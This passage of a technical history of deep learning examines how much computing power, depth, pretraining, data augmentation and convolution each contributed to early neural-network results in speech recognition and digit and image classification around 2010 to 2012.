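The networks had a better chance of outperforming existing methods in speech recognition. A recogniser cut the sound into short overlapping frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that most systems then combined two models. A hidden Markov model handled timing by treating speech as a sequence of states, such as the start, middle and end of a vowel. A Gaussian mixture model calculated how well a frame fitted each state, using a set of bell-shaped curves to describe the state's sounds.

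The DBN systems kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a network that gives a probability for every state. Such hybrids had existed since the late 1980s, some on special-purpose hardware, but they had trouble beating good Gaussian systems.

Mohamed and colleagues tried deeper networks on TIMIT, a small benchmark of read sentences. They trained on 462 speakers and tested on 24. The task is to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, and the error rate counts wrong, missing and extra ones. Each network took 11 frames at a time as input and output probabilities for 183 states. The best network had four hidden layers of 2,048 units and a fifth of 128. Its phone error rate was 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

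That comparison left out some strong competing systems. *Summary and Future Directions* (2016), a history by Microsoft researchers who took part in the work, gives 21.7% for a Gaussian system trained discriminatively, meaning it was trained to score the correct transcription higher relative to wrong ones. The Microsoft group was still interested because the network had beaten the more simply trained Gaussian systems, which older hybrids had struggled to do, and because it made different kinds of mistakes.

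Widening the networks did not reduce the error on TIMIT. With four hidden layers, the error was 23.46% at 1,024 units per layer and 23.54% at 3,072, although the wider network has about eight times as many weights. Adding a second hidden layer clearly reduced the error, but from four layers on, the test error stayed between 23% and 24%. For the largest network, one pass through the data on a single card of a Tesla S1070 took about 5 minutes in pretraining and 13 minutes in fine-tuning. The card made it possible to try many designs quickly, but by this stage using more compute to train larger networks did not improve accuracy. TIMIT has only a few hours of speech, so data was probably a tighter limit than computing power.

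Mohamed and colleagues pretrained all their networks, so their experiments cannot show what pretraining added. Others compared networks with and without pretraining on TIMIT. *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 2*, a University of Edinburgh lecture summarising the experiments, reports that pretraining always lowered the error. In *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012) credit pretraining, fine-tuning and depth for the networks' performance.

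Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues (2010), in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, then reduced the error to 20.5% by replacing the bottom layer with a more elaborate kind of RBM. They also had graphics cards, but because this technique was new, the result is little evidence of what old methods could do with more compute.

### Voice search

Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, moved to recordings of people asking their phones for businesses and places through Microsoft's Bing. The recordings included background noise, accents, music and hesitations. The group trained on 24 hours of speech and counted a query as correct only if every word was right. Their best network, with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, got 69.6% of the test queries right, compared with 63.8% for the best Gaussian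 system trained on the same recordings.

More data helped the Gaussian approach much less. The simplest Gaussian system scored 60.4% with 24 hours of speech and 62.9% with 2,100 hours, although about a tenth of the automatically collected transcripts in the larger set were wrong. The network trained on 24 hours was still well ahead of the Gaussian system trained on 2,100. Something other than a lack of data was limiting the Gaussian systems on this task.

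The experiments also varied depth and pretraining separately, at least for small networks. The best Gaussian system scored 65.5% on the development set, the recordings that researchers use to choose between designs.

| Hidden layers of 2,048 units | Queries right without pretraining | Queries right with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| 3 | not run | 69.6% |
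| 4 | not run | 70.2% |
| 5 | not run | 70.3% |

Pretraining made almost no difference with one hidden layer and added 1.3 percentage points with two. Dahl and colleagues call pretraining very important for deeper networks, but they never trained networks with three or more hidden layers without it. Their judgement therefore rests on the two-layer comparison and earlier work.

They also trained a network with a single hidden layer of about 16,000 units. It has slightly more weights than the five-layer network, though both have about 19 million, and needs about as much arithmetic per example. The wide network scored 68.6% and the deep one 70.3%. Making a single layer eight times larger had gained half a point, and arranging about the same number of weights in five layers gained another 1.7 points. Faster hardware alone would not have produced that second gain, because a researcher with enough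 computing power to train the wide network could also have trained the deep one.

The largest improvement came from training the network to predict context-dependent states, which distinguish the same sound in different surroundings. Older hybrids usually predicted the parts of a phone without regard to its neighbours. When Dahl and colleagues made the change in a network with one hidden layer, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 68.1%. Gaussian systems had long used such states, but Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, recall that researchers had assumed there were too many of them, often thousands, for an MLP to predict accurately.

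Training the best system took about four days on a Tesla C1060 card, including 62 hours of pretraining and two rounds of fine-tuning at 16.8 hours each. Dahl and colleagues found the card about 30 times as fast as the CPU in their setup, so the same training would have taken about four months on the CPU alone.

But a network with one hidden layer and no pretraining had already beaten the best Gaussian system by 2.5 points on the development set. It has about an eighth as many weights as the five-layer network, so if training time scales with the number of weights, one round of training would take roughly two hours on the GPU and less than three days on the CPU. If that estimate is right, anyone who tried the right outputs could have achieved about two fifths of the final gain over the Gaussian system with little computing power. The history from Microsoft suggests that others may have tried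 similar ideas earlier and lacked the computing power and data for networks of this size. That is plausible for the five-layer system, but the belief that an MLP could not handle so many states looks like the bigger obstacle for the small network.

### Telephone conversations

The voice search data was Microsoft's own, and many speech researchers wanted to see results on a public benchmark. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported results on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. They trained on 309 hours of speech, nearly 13 times as much as Dahl and colleagues had used, and cut the word error rate to 18.5%, from 27.4% for a discriminatively trained Gaussian system.

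The follow-up by Seide, Li and colleagues breaks down the gain on a second test set, where the Gaussian system got 23.6% of words wrong. A network with one hidden layer that took a single frame as input got 26.0% wrong. Giving it 11 frames at once lowered the error to 22.4%. With the same number of weights, 45 million, arranged in seven layers of 2,048 units, the error fell to 17.1%. Better-aligned labels and the removal of small weights then lowered it to 16.1%.

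A single layer of 16,000 units only reduced the error rate to 22.1%, although it has about three and a half times as many weights as the seven-layer network. Even with hundreds of hours of speech, enlarging a shallow network barely helped, while adding layers removed nearly a quarter of the errors without requiring more weights. This is stronger evidence for the benefit of depth than the voice search comparison.

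The seven-layer network started from DBN pretraining, but it may not have needed it. Seide and colleagues found that the benefit of DBN pretraining was largest with two hidden layers and shrank as they added more. They think this is because the method's approximations build up from layer to layer. A simpler kind of pretraining, which adds one layer at a time using labels and ordinary backpropagation, did slightly better than DBN pretraining. According to the Microsoft history, the Switchboard work showed that pretraining sometimes helps but is not critical.

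*Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Eversole and colleagues, 2012) gives the training times on one Tesla S2070 card and the word error rates on the same two test sets. All the networks have seven hidden layers.

| Hours of speech | Units per layer | States to predict | Days of training | Error, second test set | Error, main test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
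| 309 | 2,048 | 9,304 | 5.4 | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| 309 | 2,048 | 32,000 | 11.5 | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| 2,000 | 2,048 | 32,000 | 39.1 | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| 2,000 | 3,072 | 32,000 | 58.8 | 14.4% | 15.6% |

Unlike on TIMIT, bigger networks helped here on the same data, but the gains were moderate. Predicting more states reduced the error by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and widening the layers reduced it by 0.4 to 0.5. The extra speech helped more, especially on the main test set, where it reduced the error from 19.5% to 16.0%, but training on it took more than three times as long. The researchers needed both the recordings and the computing power, so the gain cannot be credited to either alone.

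Extra speech helped the Gaussian systems as well. Their error on the main test set fell from 27.4% with 309 hours to 23.0% with 2,000, and to 20.5% with a further refinement of the input features. They also had an advantage in training because their examples could be spread over hundreds of servers, as with linear SVMs. A network's weights had to be updated after every few hundred frames. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with 100 million weights, each server would have to send and receive 400 megabytes about twice a second, so networks were mostly trained on one machine. Chen's group partly avoided the problem by putting different layers on different cards in the same machine, which made training 3.3 times as fast on four cards with no loss of accuracy.

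Intel's measurements, corrected for the age of the processor, suggested that a graphics card was about 4 to 10 times as fast as a well-programmed processor. At that ratio, the 5.4-day network would have needed three to eight weeks without a card, and the 58.8-day one eight to nineteen months. The ratio is for an older card, so the true times may be longer. According to Chen and colleagues, speech researchers had been used to training runs of a few weeks only a few years before. A single run of the smaller network was therefore probably feasible on a processor, but finding a good design takes many runs. For the largest network, the 59 days needed even with a card were a serious obstacle.

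### Larger networks and less pretraining

Researchers soon built unsupervised networks with far more than the 100 million parameters that Raina and colleagues had aimed for. In 2012 a group led by Quoc Le trained one with more than a billion parameters, using 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines for a few days. Although the training images were unlabelled, some of the network's units learned to respond to particular objects, including human faces. The work used ordinary processors, which shows that groups able to afford a thousand machines could reach this scale without graphics cards.

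In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on three machines with four graphics cards each. The main difficulty was communication between machines. A card could compute the weight changes for one image in milliseconds, but copying 250 million parameters to another machine over an ordinary network took at least 8 seconds. They split each neural network across the cards, with every card handling one region of the image, and connected the machines with much faster links.

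Coates and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters on 10 million YouTube thumbnails. Like Le's, it was a stack of autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing their input. It was trained layer by layer, like a DBN, but did not use RBMs. They then looked for the single unit that best separated pictures of an object from other pictures. They also trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters on 16 machines.

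| Object | Guessing | Best unit, 1.8 billion parameters | Best unit, 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The network with six times as many parameters did worse on all three. Tuning its settings helped slightly, and Coates and colleagues concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Both networks used the same 10 million images, so a shortage of data could also explain the result, but in either case more computing power alone was no longer enough. Comparing single units is also a narrow test, and a classifier that combined many of them might have ranked the two networks differently.

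Speech researchers kept using large networks but came to rely less on unsupervised pretraining. In *Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Jaitly and Nguyen (2012) still used DBN pretraining when they trained on 5,870 hours of voice searches and beat Google's best Gaussian system. Two years later, *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) described pretraining as an early hypothesis about why deep networks worked well, and cited several benchmarks on which networks with random starting weights had matched the best results. Those networks were deep MLPs trained with backpropagation, much like the ones researchers had given up on before 2006.

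## Plain multilayer perceptrons on handwritten digits, 2010

While speech researchers were still pretraining their deep networks, a group at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, tried training them without pretraining. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Luca Maria Gambardella and Jürgen Schmidhuber noted that the leading methods on MNIST kept getting more complicated, with elaborate SVMs, mixtures of SVMs and networks, and CNNs with pretrained layers. They asked whether this complexity was necessary, or whether one could "simply train really big plain MLPs". They knew of no literature on the question. Deep MLPs had a poor reputation, and training a large one for hundreds or thousands of epochs could take weeks or months on an ordinary computer.

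In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained five plain multilayer perceptrons on a graphics card. The best misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, slightly below the 0.39% and 0.40% of the best earlier convolutional networks.

### Five networks

The method was online backpropagation in nearly its plainest form. After every image, each weight w changes by

Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

where E is the network's error on that image and η is again the step size, or learning rate. It started at 0.001 and shrank by a constant factor after every epoch, down to 0.000001. The group used no pretraining and no momentum (a common addition that carries part of each change over into the next). The starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05.

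| Network | Units in each hidden layer | Weights, millions | Hours | Test error | Lowest test error during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% | 0.44% |
| 2 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| 4 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| 5 | nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% | 0.43% |

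All five networks ran on a desktop computer with one GTX 280. For the main result, the group tested the version of each network that did best on the original training images. The versions in the last column could only be chosen by looking at the test answers, so 0.35% is the fair figure for network 4.

The card updated as many as 5 billion weights a second. At that rate, an epoch of network 4 takes about 145 seconds, plus 9 seconds to prepare the images. In 114.5 hours, the network could therefore train for roughly 2,700 epochs, or 160 million images. The networks in the pretraining experiment that Bengio describes were trained on only ten million, so the network without pretraining may have stopped training too early, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

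Nine hidden layers ought to have caused trouble, given the vanishing gradient problem, but network 5 still reached 0.44%. Part of the explanation is the squeezing function, 1.7159 tanh(0.6666a), which LeCun and colleagues had used in 1998. Its slope reaches 1.14, against 0.25 for the logistic function. The layers were also wide. The error signal at a unit is a sum over all the units above it, here 1,000 of them, and the random starting weights have a typical size of 0.029. At the start of training, each layer therefore multiplies the signal by about

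√1,000 × 0.029 × 1.14 ≈ 1.04

The real factor is a little lower, because the slope falls as a unit's input moves away from zero, but the signal still gets through. With only 100 units per layer, the factor would be 0.33, and the signal would shrink about 7,000-fold over eight steps. Starting weights three times as large would have fixed this without extra computation. A researcher who tried deep networks on a small scale with the wrong starting weights could easily have concluded that depth did not work.

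### Deforming the digits

Network 4 has about 200 weights for every training image, enough to memorise all 60,000. To prevent this, Cireşan and colleagues applied new deformations to the whole training set at the start of every epoch. These changed the pixels but were slight enough that each digit kept its correct label.

Affine deformations apply the same transformation to the whole image. The program rotated or slanted each digit by a random angle of up to 15 degrees, or up to 7.5 degrees for 1s and 7s because they look similar. It also stretched or shrank each digit by a maximum of 15 to 20% in each direction.

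Elastic deformations imitate the uncontrolled wobble of hand muscles. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) introduced them for MNIST, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Give every pixel a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement, each between −1 and 1.
2. Blur these displacements with a bell-shaped filter of width σ, so that neighbouring pixels move together.
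3. Multiply them by a number α, which sets the strength of the effect.
4. For each pixel of the new image, look up the brightness at the displaced point in the old one.

The displaced point usually falls between pixels, so the last step blends the brightness of the four pixels around it. Suppose the point lies three quarters of the way across and halfway up a square whose top corners have brightness 3 and 7 and whose bottom corners have 5 and 9. Blending horizontally gives 6 along the top and 8 along the bottom, and blending those vertically gives 7. σ matters most. An intermediate value bends the strokes, while a very small one scatters the pixels at random and a very large one shifts the whole digit to one side.

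A network trained this way rarely sees the same image twice, so it can't keep lowering its error by memorising exact pixels and has to rely on features that survive the bending. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), from the same group a year later, reports the size of the effect in small MLPs with one hidden layer of 800 units. Seven trained without deformation got between 1.72% and 1.91% of test digits wrong, while seven trained with it got between 0.62% and 0.72% wrong. Even small shifts help a lot. Schmidhuber's retrospective, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), gives an error of 0.95% for plain backpropagation with small shifts and no other deformation.

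On this task, more computing power also meant more training data, because generating the deformed images takes computation. Deforming the training set once took 93 seconds on the CPU alone, or about 70 hours over 2,700 epochs. Moving the slowest step to the GPU cut this to 9 seconds, or about 7 hours in all.

People had to supply the knowledge of which changes leave a digit's identity intact, because more computing power could not provide it. Digits are an unusually easy case. Hocke and Martinetz (2012), in *Experience in Training (Deep) Multi-Layer Perceptrons to Classify Digits*, point out that suitable deformations may be known for handwritten digits but not in general. Their first tests with similar networks also gave error rates well above IDSIA's, so the method was harder to follow than its description suggests.

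### A smaller network from 2003

In the work that introduced elastic deformation, Simard and colleagues trained an MLP with a single hidden layer of 800 units. It got 1.6% of test digits wrong without deformation, 1.1% with affine deformation and 0.7% with elastic deformation. Comparing it with network 4 comes closest to isolating the effect of compute, but the two differed in many other ways.

| | 2003 network | 2010 network |
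|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | one | five |
| Weights | about 0.68 million | 12.11 million |
| Original images for training | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Deformation | elastic, σ = 4, α = 34 | elastic, σ = 5 to 6, α = 36 to 38, plus affine |
| Learning rate | 0.005, multiplied by 0.3 every 100 epochs | 0.001, falling every epoch to 0.000001 |
| Length of training | hundreds of epochs | up to about 2,700 epochs |
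| Test error | 0.7% | 0.35% |

The two studies may also have used different measures of error in training. Simard's group got 0.7% with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, but 0.9% with squared error. Cireşan and colleagues followed a textbook version of backpropagation that normally uses squared error. If they kept to it, 0.9% is the fairer baseline, and the larger network improved on the earlier result by more than the table suggests.

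The 800-unit networks from 2011 are a better control. The same group trained them with similar deformations, and their error averaged 0.69%, almost exactly the 2003 figure. The change of laboratory, data split and learning rate therefore explains little of the improvement. Most of it must come from larger, deeper networks and possibly longer training (the group does not report how long the small networks trained). Some may still come from tuning. When Cireşan and colleagues varied σ and α for the 800-unit networks, the errors ranged from 0.55% to 0.94%, and the lowest is close to network 1's 0.49%.

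Training time may also have mattered before networks were trained on graphics cards. In 1998, researchers reported a 1.6% error rate for an MLP with 1,000 hidden units and affine deformation. Simard's group later got 1.1% with only 800 units, so network size cannot explain the improvement. The group suggested that it came from computers about 30 times faster, which made hundreds of training epochs practical, and from using cross-entropy, which trained faster than squared error.

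### Size, depth and training time

The error fell with each increase in size from network 1 to network 4. Network 4 had nine times as many weights as network 1 and took nearly five times as many hours to train, and it made 35 errors instead of 49, a reduction of 29%. If size made no difference, four networks would come out in exactly this order about one time in 24. This is only decent evidence that size helped, because each network was trained once. Among the seven 800-unit networks that differed only in their random start, the number of errors typically varied by about four, which is as large as the gap between some neighbouring rows of the table.

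Network 5 breaks the pattern. It has a third more weights than network 3 and trained for 107.7 hours instead of 66.7, yet it made 44 errors against 41. A difference of three errors could easily be chance, so the network's shape did not necessarily do harm, but there is no sign that the extra 41 hours helped. Cireşan and colleagues write that performance clearly profits from more hidden layers and more units per layer. Their table supports that only when both grow together, since network 5 has the most layers but ranks only third in accuracy.

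For a given network, longer training lowered the error. Networks with up to 12 million weights fell below 1% error within 20 to 30 epochs, in under two hours. About 112 more hours of training brought network 4's error down to 0.35%. This fits the definition of a compute-limited network fairly well, although each extra epoch also added 60,000 new deformed images.

### Thirty-five errors against thirty-nine

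Cireşan and colleagues call their result significantly better than the earlier records. In the statistical sense it isn't, at least on the error counts alone. When errors are rare, the count on a random test set varies with a standard deviation of about its own square root. For two independent counts n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference is

√(n₁ + n₂)

For 35 and 39 errors, this is 8.6, more than twice the gap of 4. The last column below gives the chance that two equally good systems would differ by at least as much as these did.

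| Rival of network 4 | Errors | Gap | Standard error | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CNN, 2006 | 39 | 4 | 8.6 | 64% |
| CNN of 2003, as published | 40 | 5 | 8.7 | 56% |
| CNN of 2003, exact count | 42 | 7 | 8.8 | 43% |
| MLP with 800 units, 2003 | about 70 | 35 | 10.2 | under 0.1% |

Keysers obtained the CNN's individual answers from Simard and gave the exact count in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007). The published figure of 0.4% was rounded.

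Treating the counts as independent is too strict, because all these systems read the same 10,000 digits and tend to stumble over the same ugly ones. A paired test ignores every digit that both systems get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number that only the old system misreads and c the number that only the new one misreads. According to Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, the new system is better with 95% confidence if

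b − c ≥ 1.7 √(b + c)

For 39 errors against 35, b − c is 4, and the condition holds only if c is zero, meaning that network 4 misread no digit that the pretrained CNN got right. Against the 2003 CNN, which made 42 errors, the condition holds only if network 4 misread no more than about four digits that the CNN got right, so at least 31 of its 35 errors would have to be among the CNN's 42.

Keysers provides a real example with the same totals. He calculated that a majority vote of four earlier systems, with Simard's CNN breaking ties, would have made 35 errors, equalling the 2010 record several years before it was set. His lists show that the vote corrected 13 of the CNN's mistakes and added 6. The difference of 7 falls just short of the threshold of about 7.4, and Keysers's own method, which redraws the test set at random many times, gave a 94% probability of a real improvement. The CNN took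 part in this vote, and a completely separate system would probably share fewer of its errors. The best SVM in Keysers's study had only 20 in common with the CNN.

Cireşan and colleagues printed pictures of the 35 digits their network misread, and Keysers lists the index numbers of the 42 test digits that the 2003 CNN misread. Matching the pictures to the test set would allow a paired test of the two networks. Without that, the record is better described as a tie.

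The 0.35% also looks better than it should because it is the best result of five networks, and because researchers had been comparing methods on the same test digits for over a decade. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that had never been distributed and found somewhat higher errors on them. The error of an 800-unit MLP trained without deformation rose from 1.61% to 2.02%. But the ranking of the methods they tried hardly changed, so old comparisons on MNIST are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

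A tie is still remarkable, because an MLP has no built-in knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together. It would learn exactly as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Simard and colleagues had concluded in 2003 that an MLP could not easily infer this structure, even from a large set of deformed images. Seven years later, a bigger MLP trained on deformed images recognised digits about as well as the best CNNs, and it beat the old 800-unit MLP by far more than chance would explain. Deep MLPs could therefore be trained from random weights and could compete on this task.

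### Seven networks instead of one

In March 2011, Cireşan and colleagues trained six more networks with the same layers as network 4 and combined all seven into a committee, which averages its members' outputs. To make the members err on different digits, they rescaled the training digits (except 1s) to a fixed width that varied by network, from 10 to 20 pixels. The individual networks had error rates between 0.35% and 0.52%, and the committee had an error rate of 0.31%.

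That is four errors fewer than the best member, a difference that could again easily be due to chance. The evidence for committees is better in the group's experiments with 800-unit networks. Seven of these networks, trained on deformed digits of the usual proportions, had an average error rate of 0.69% separately and 0.56% as a committee. When most members were trained on digits of a different width, their separate error rates were about the same but the committee's was 0.43%, so the improvement came largely from making the members different.

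These seven small networks have about 4.8 million weights between them and do as well as network 5, which has 8.86 million. They can also train at the same time on separate machines without exchanging weights. A laboratory with many ordinary computers could have trained such a group without waiting for a faster chip, although each network would still have needed its own long training run.

### Memory speed

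Training used only about 3% of the GTX 280's peak arithmetic speed. For each image, each weight requires a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, two more operations in the backward pass and another two in the update, or six in total. At 5 billion weight updates a second, the card did 30 billion operations a second, compared with a peak of 933 billion. TechPowerUp gives a lower peak of 622 billion, which would raise the share to about 5%.

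Memory was much busier. The weights of network 4 take up 48 MB, a hundred times more than the 480 KB of fast shared memory on the whole chip, so the card had to fetch them again for every image. The group's program reads each weight once going forward, once going back and once for the update, and then writes it. That is four transfers of four bytes:

5 billion × 16 bytes = 80 GB per second

The card's memory bandwidth limit is 141.7 GB a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 260/280 Review*, so training used more than half of it. The bottom layer skips the backward step, which lowers the training figure slightly. The main forward routine alone reached 115 GB a second. At the card's limits, memory would allow at most 8.9 billion updates a second, and arithmetic about 100 to 155 billion. Some of the remaining loss came from layers too small to fill the card, such as the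 output layer, whose ten units occupied only 3% of it.

Updating after every batch of 100 images would let the card use each weight 100 times per fetch. Training would run through the images much faster, but it might produce a worse network. Yadav and Bottou tried several batch sizes on MLPs with one hidden layer and could reproduce an old 1.6% error rate only with batches of five images or fewer. Online training may therefore have been worth the slower training speed.

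The same arithmetic is further evidence that slow CPU code inflated the group's 40-fold speed-up. Running 40 times slower than the GPU, the CPU would make 125 million updates a second, which takes 0.75 billion operations and 2 GB of memory traffic per second. At 2.66 GHz, that is about one operation every three or four clock cycles on a single core. The program therefore made poor use of both the CPU's arithmetic capacity and its memory bandwidth.

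### Hardware against algorithms

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they added that the future would belong to methods that combine the two. The table of five networks can't settle this, because all five used the same card and the same algorithm. It shows only the effect of more weights and longer training, which brought diminishing returns. Network 1, with about twice the weights of an 800-unit network, had an error rate of 0.49%. A further ninefold increase in weights led to 14 fewer errors on 10,000 test digits.

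The results for the 800-unit networks allow a rough division of the credit between method and computing power. Deformation, an advance in method, lowered their average error from 1.80% to 0.69%, and the larger network 4 reached 0.35%. Deformation therefore removed about three times as many errors as the increase in network size. The group says it was also essential to keep MLPs with up to 12 million weights from overfitting, so a faster graphics card would probably have achieved much less without it.

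The comparison with convolution supports their claim better. In 2003, with elastic deformation used for both, switching from an MLP to a CNN lowered the error from 0.7% to 0.4%. By 2010 the MLP had closed that gap with no change of architecture except more and larger layers. Based on its published layout, Simard's CNN needs about 0.3 million multiplications to classify a digit, while network 4 needs about 12 million, or 40 times as many. The group measured its GPU as 40 times as fast as a CPU, so nearly all of the added speed went to making up for the lack of convolution. Faster hardware had replaced convolution on this one task, seven years after convolution had produced much the same error rate on an ordinary computer. The group soon adopted convolution itself, and in 2011 its CNN matched the 0.35% error rate, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues report in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional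 Neural Networks for Image Classification*.

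## Convolutional networks on GPUs and the image benchmarks of 2011

In 2011 the IDSIA group, which now included Jonathan Masci, trained CNNs on graphics cards and tested them on photographs as well as digits. Cireşan and colleagues trained most of their photograph networks several times from different random starting weights and often changed one thing at a time. Their results therefore show the effect of network size separately from the effects of data and design more clearly than the results from the five MLPs of 2010. More layers helped on digits, but on photographs most of the improvement came from shifting the training images and from a hand-designed filter.

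| Benchmark | IDSIA CNN | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.35% | 0.35%, the group's own MLP |
| NORB, photographed toys | 2.53% | 2.87%, a neural network trained on a graphics card |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 19.51% | 20.40%, a single layer of learned features |

The MNIST figure comes from one network. The other two are averages, over 100 runs for NORB and five for CIFAR-10.

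### Convolution, pooling and random connections

The units of a CNN are arranged in grids called maps. In a convolutional layer, the unit at position (x, y) of map m computes

h_m(x, y) = f(b_m + Σ_k Σ_uv W_mk(u, v) h_k(x(S + 1) + u, y(S + 1) + v))

Here k runs over the maps of the layer below that feed into map m, u and v run over the K by K weights of the filter W_mk, and b_m is an offset. The function f is the same scaled tanh that the group used in its MLPs. S is the number of positions the filter skips between one unit and the next. If the lower map has N units on each side, the new map has

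(N − K)/(S + 1) + 1

units on each side. With a filter of 5 by 5 and S = 1, a map of 29 by 29 units produces one of 13 by 13.

A max-pooling layer then divides each map into small squares and keeps only the largest value in each. If a feature moves by a pixel but stays inside its square, the output does not change. During backpropagation, the error signal goes only to the unit that had the largest value. Older CNNs averaged the values or skipped some of them. *Evaluation of Pooling Operations in Convolutional Architectures for Object Recognition* (Scherer, Müller and Behnke, 2010) compared max-pooling with averaging in otherwise identical networks on NORB. The mean error over five runs of each network was 5.22% with max-pooling and 7.32% with averaging, although the averaging network had slightly more weights. This improvement came from a design change that required no extra computing power.

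The number of filters grows quickly as layers get wider. If 100 maps all feed into 120 maps, the layer needs 12,000 filters, and the program has to apply each one at every position. For MNIST the group connected each map to a random selection of the maps below. Scherer and colleagues had found that sparse connections give no better accuracy than full ones with the same number of weights, so the main benefit of sparse connections was probably to make deep networks practical to compute.

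The top layers are an ordinary MLP, and the group trained the whole network online, much as in 2010.

### Dividing the work among threads

The group used two GTX 480 and two GTX 580 cards, both newer than the GTX 280. In the forward pass, one block of threads computes one map, and each thread computes one unit. A block can hold at most 1,024 threads, so the program assigns a block to each row of larger maps.

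All the threads in a block need the same filter weights, so the card can use each fetched weight at many positions. In the MLPs, the card used each fetched weight for only one multiplication in the forward pass. Convolution therefore removed much of the memory bottleneck that had slowed online training.

The backward pass is harder to divide up. Each lower unit fed several upper units and has to collect an error signal from all of them. If every upper unit sent its share downwards, many threads would try to change the same number at once, and the card would have to make them take turns. The group's program instead gives each lower unit a thread that finds the upper units it fed and adds up their shares. In one direction, lower unit i fed the upper units x for which

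⌈(i − K + 1)/(S + 1)⌉ ≤ x ≤ ⌊i/(S + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding up on the left and down on the right, and x must also lie inside the map. For i = 10, K = 5 and S = 1, these are units 3, 4 and 5. Across both directions the thread collects up to nine signals from each upper map. For the weight changes, the program gives each filter a block and each weight in it a thread.

Cireşan and colleagues found that their GPU code ran 10 to 60 times faster than a CPU version optimised only by the compiler. The speed-up was smallest for small networks, which fit in the CPU's cache and leave much of the GPU idle. One training epoch of the largest NORB network took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on a Core i7-920 CPU.

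The layer sizes allow a rough check of that baseline. The network has 300 maps of 46 by 46 units in its first convolutional layer and 500 maps of 20 by 20 in its second. If every map in the second layer connects to all 300 below, a forward pass takes about 1.1 billion multiplications. An epoch, including validation and testing, then takes about 260 trillion operations. The card did about 125 billion operations a second and the processor about 2 billion.

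The processor's four cores could in theory do 85 billion operations a second, so the CPU program used about 2.5% of their capacity, or less if the connections were sparse. CPU code that reached half that peak would have been only about three times slower than the card. The GPU program could have been faster too, since the group relied on the new cards' cache instead of tuning memory access by hand. Switching from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 alone made it two to three times faster.

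### Layers on MNIST

The group trained four CNNs on deformed digits for up to 500 epochs.

| Convolutional layers (maps) | Fully connected layer | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 60 | none | 1.02% |
| 20, 60 | 150 units | 0.55% |
| 20, 60, 100 | 150 units | 0.38% |
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 150 units | 0.35% |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from adding one fully connected layer of 150 units. Adding another convolutional layer removed 17 of the remaining 55 errors, and going from three convolutional layers to six removed only three more, which could easily be chance. The networks also differed in filter size and in how many positions the filters skipped, so depth may not explain all of the improvement. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) considered MNIST almost solved. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, an earlier report on the same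 experiments, they add that the deepest network's error rate fell as low as 0.27% during training, but identifying that point required the test answers.

The deeper networks needed fewer epochs, although each epoch took longer. The deepest had an error rate of 0.97% after three epochs and 0.48% after 17, while the network with three convolutional layers needed 34 epochs to get below 0.5%. The large MLPs of 2010 had taken 20 to 30 epochs just to get below 1%. On this task, the knowledge about images built into the convolutional networks replaced some of the extra training that the MLPs had needed.

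### Shifted images and wider layers on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes include airplanes, cats, dogs, ships and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The objects vary in size and position, the backgrounds differ, and some images show only part of the object. Classifying these images is closer than classifying MNIST digits to what Geman and colleagues had in mind, which was recognizing objects in real scenes.

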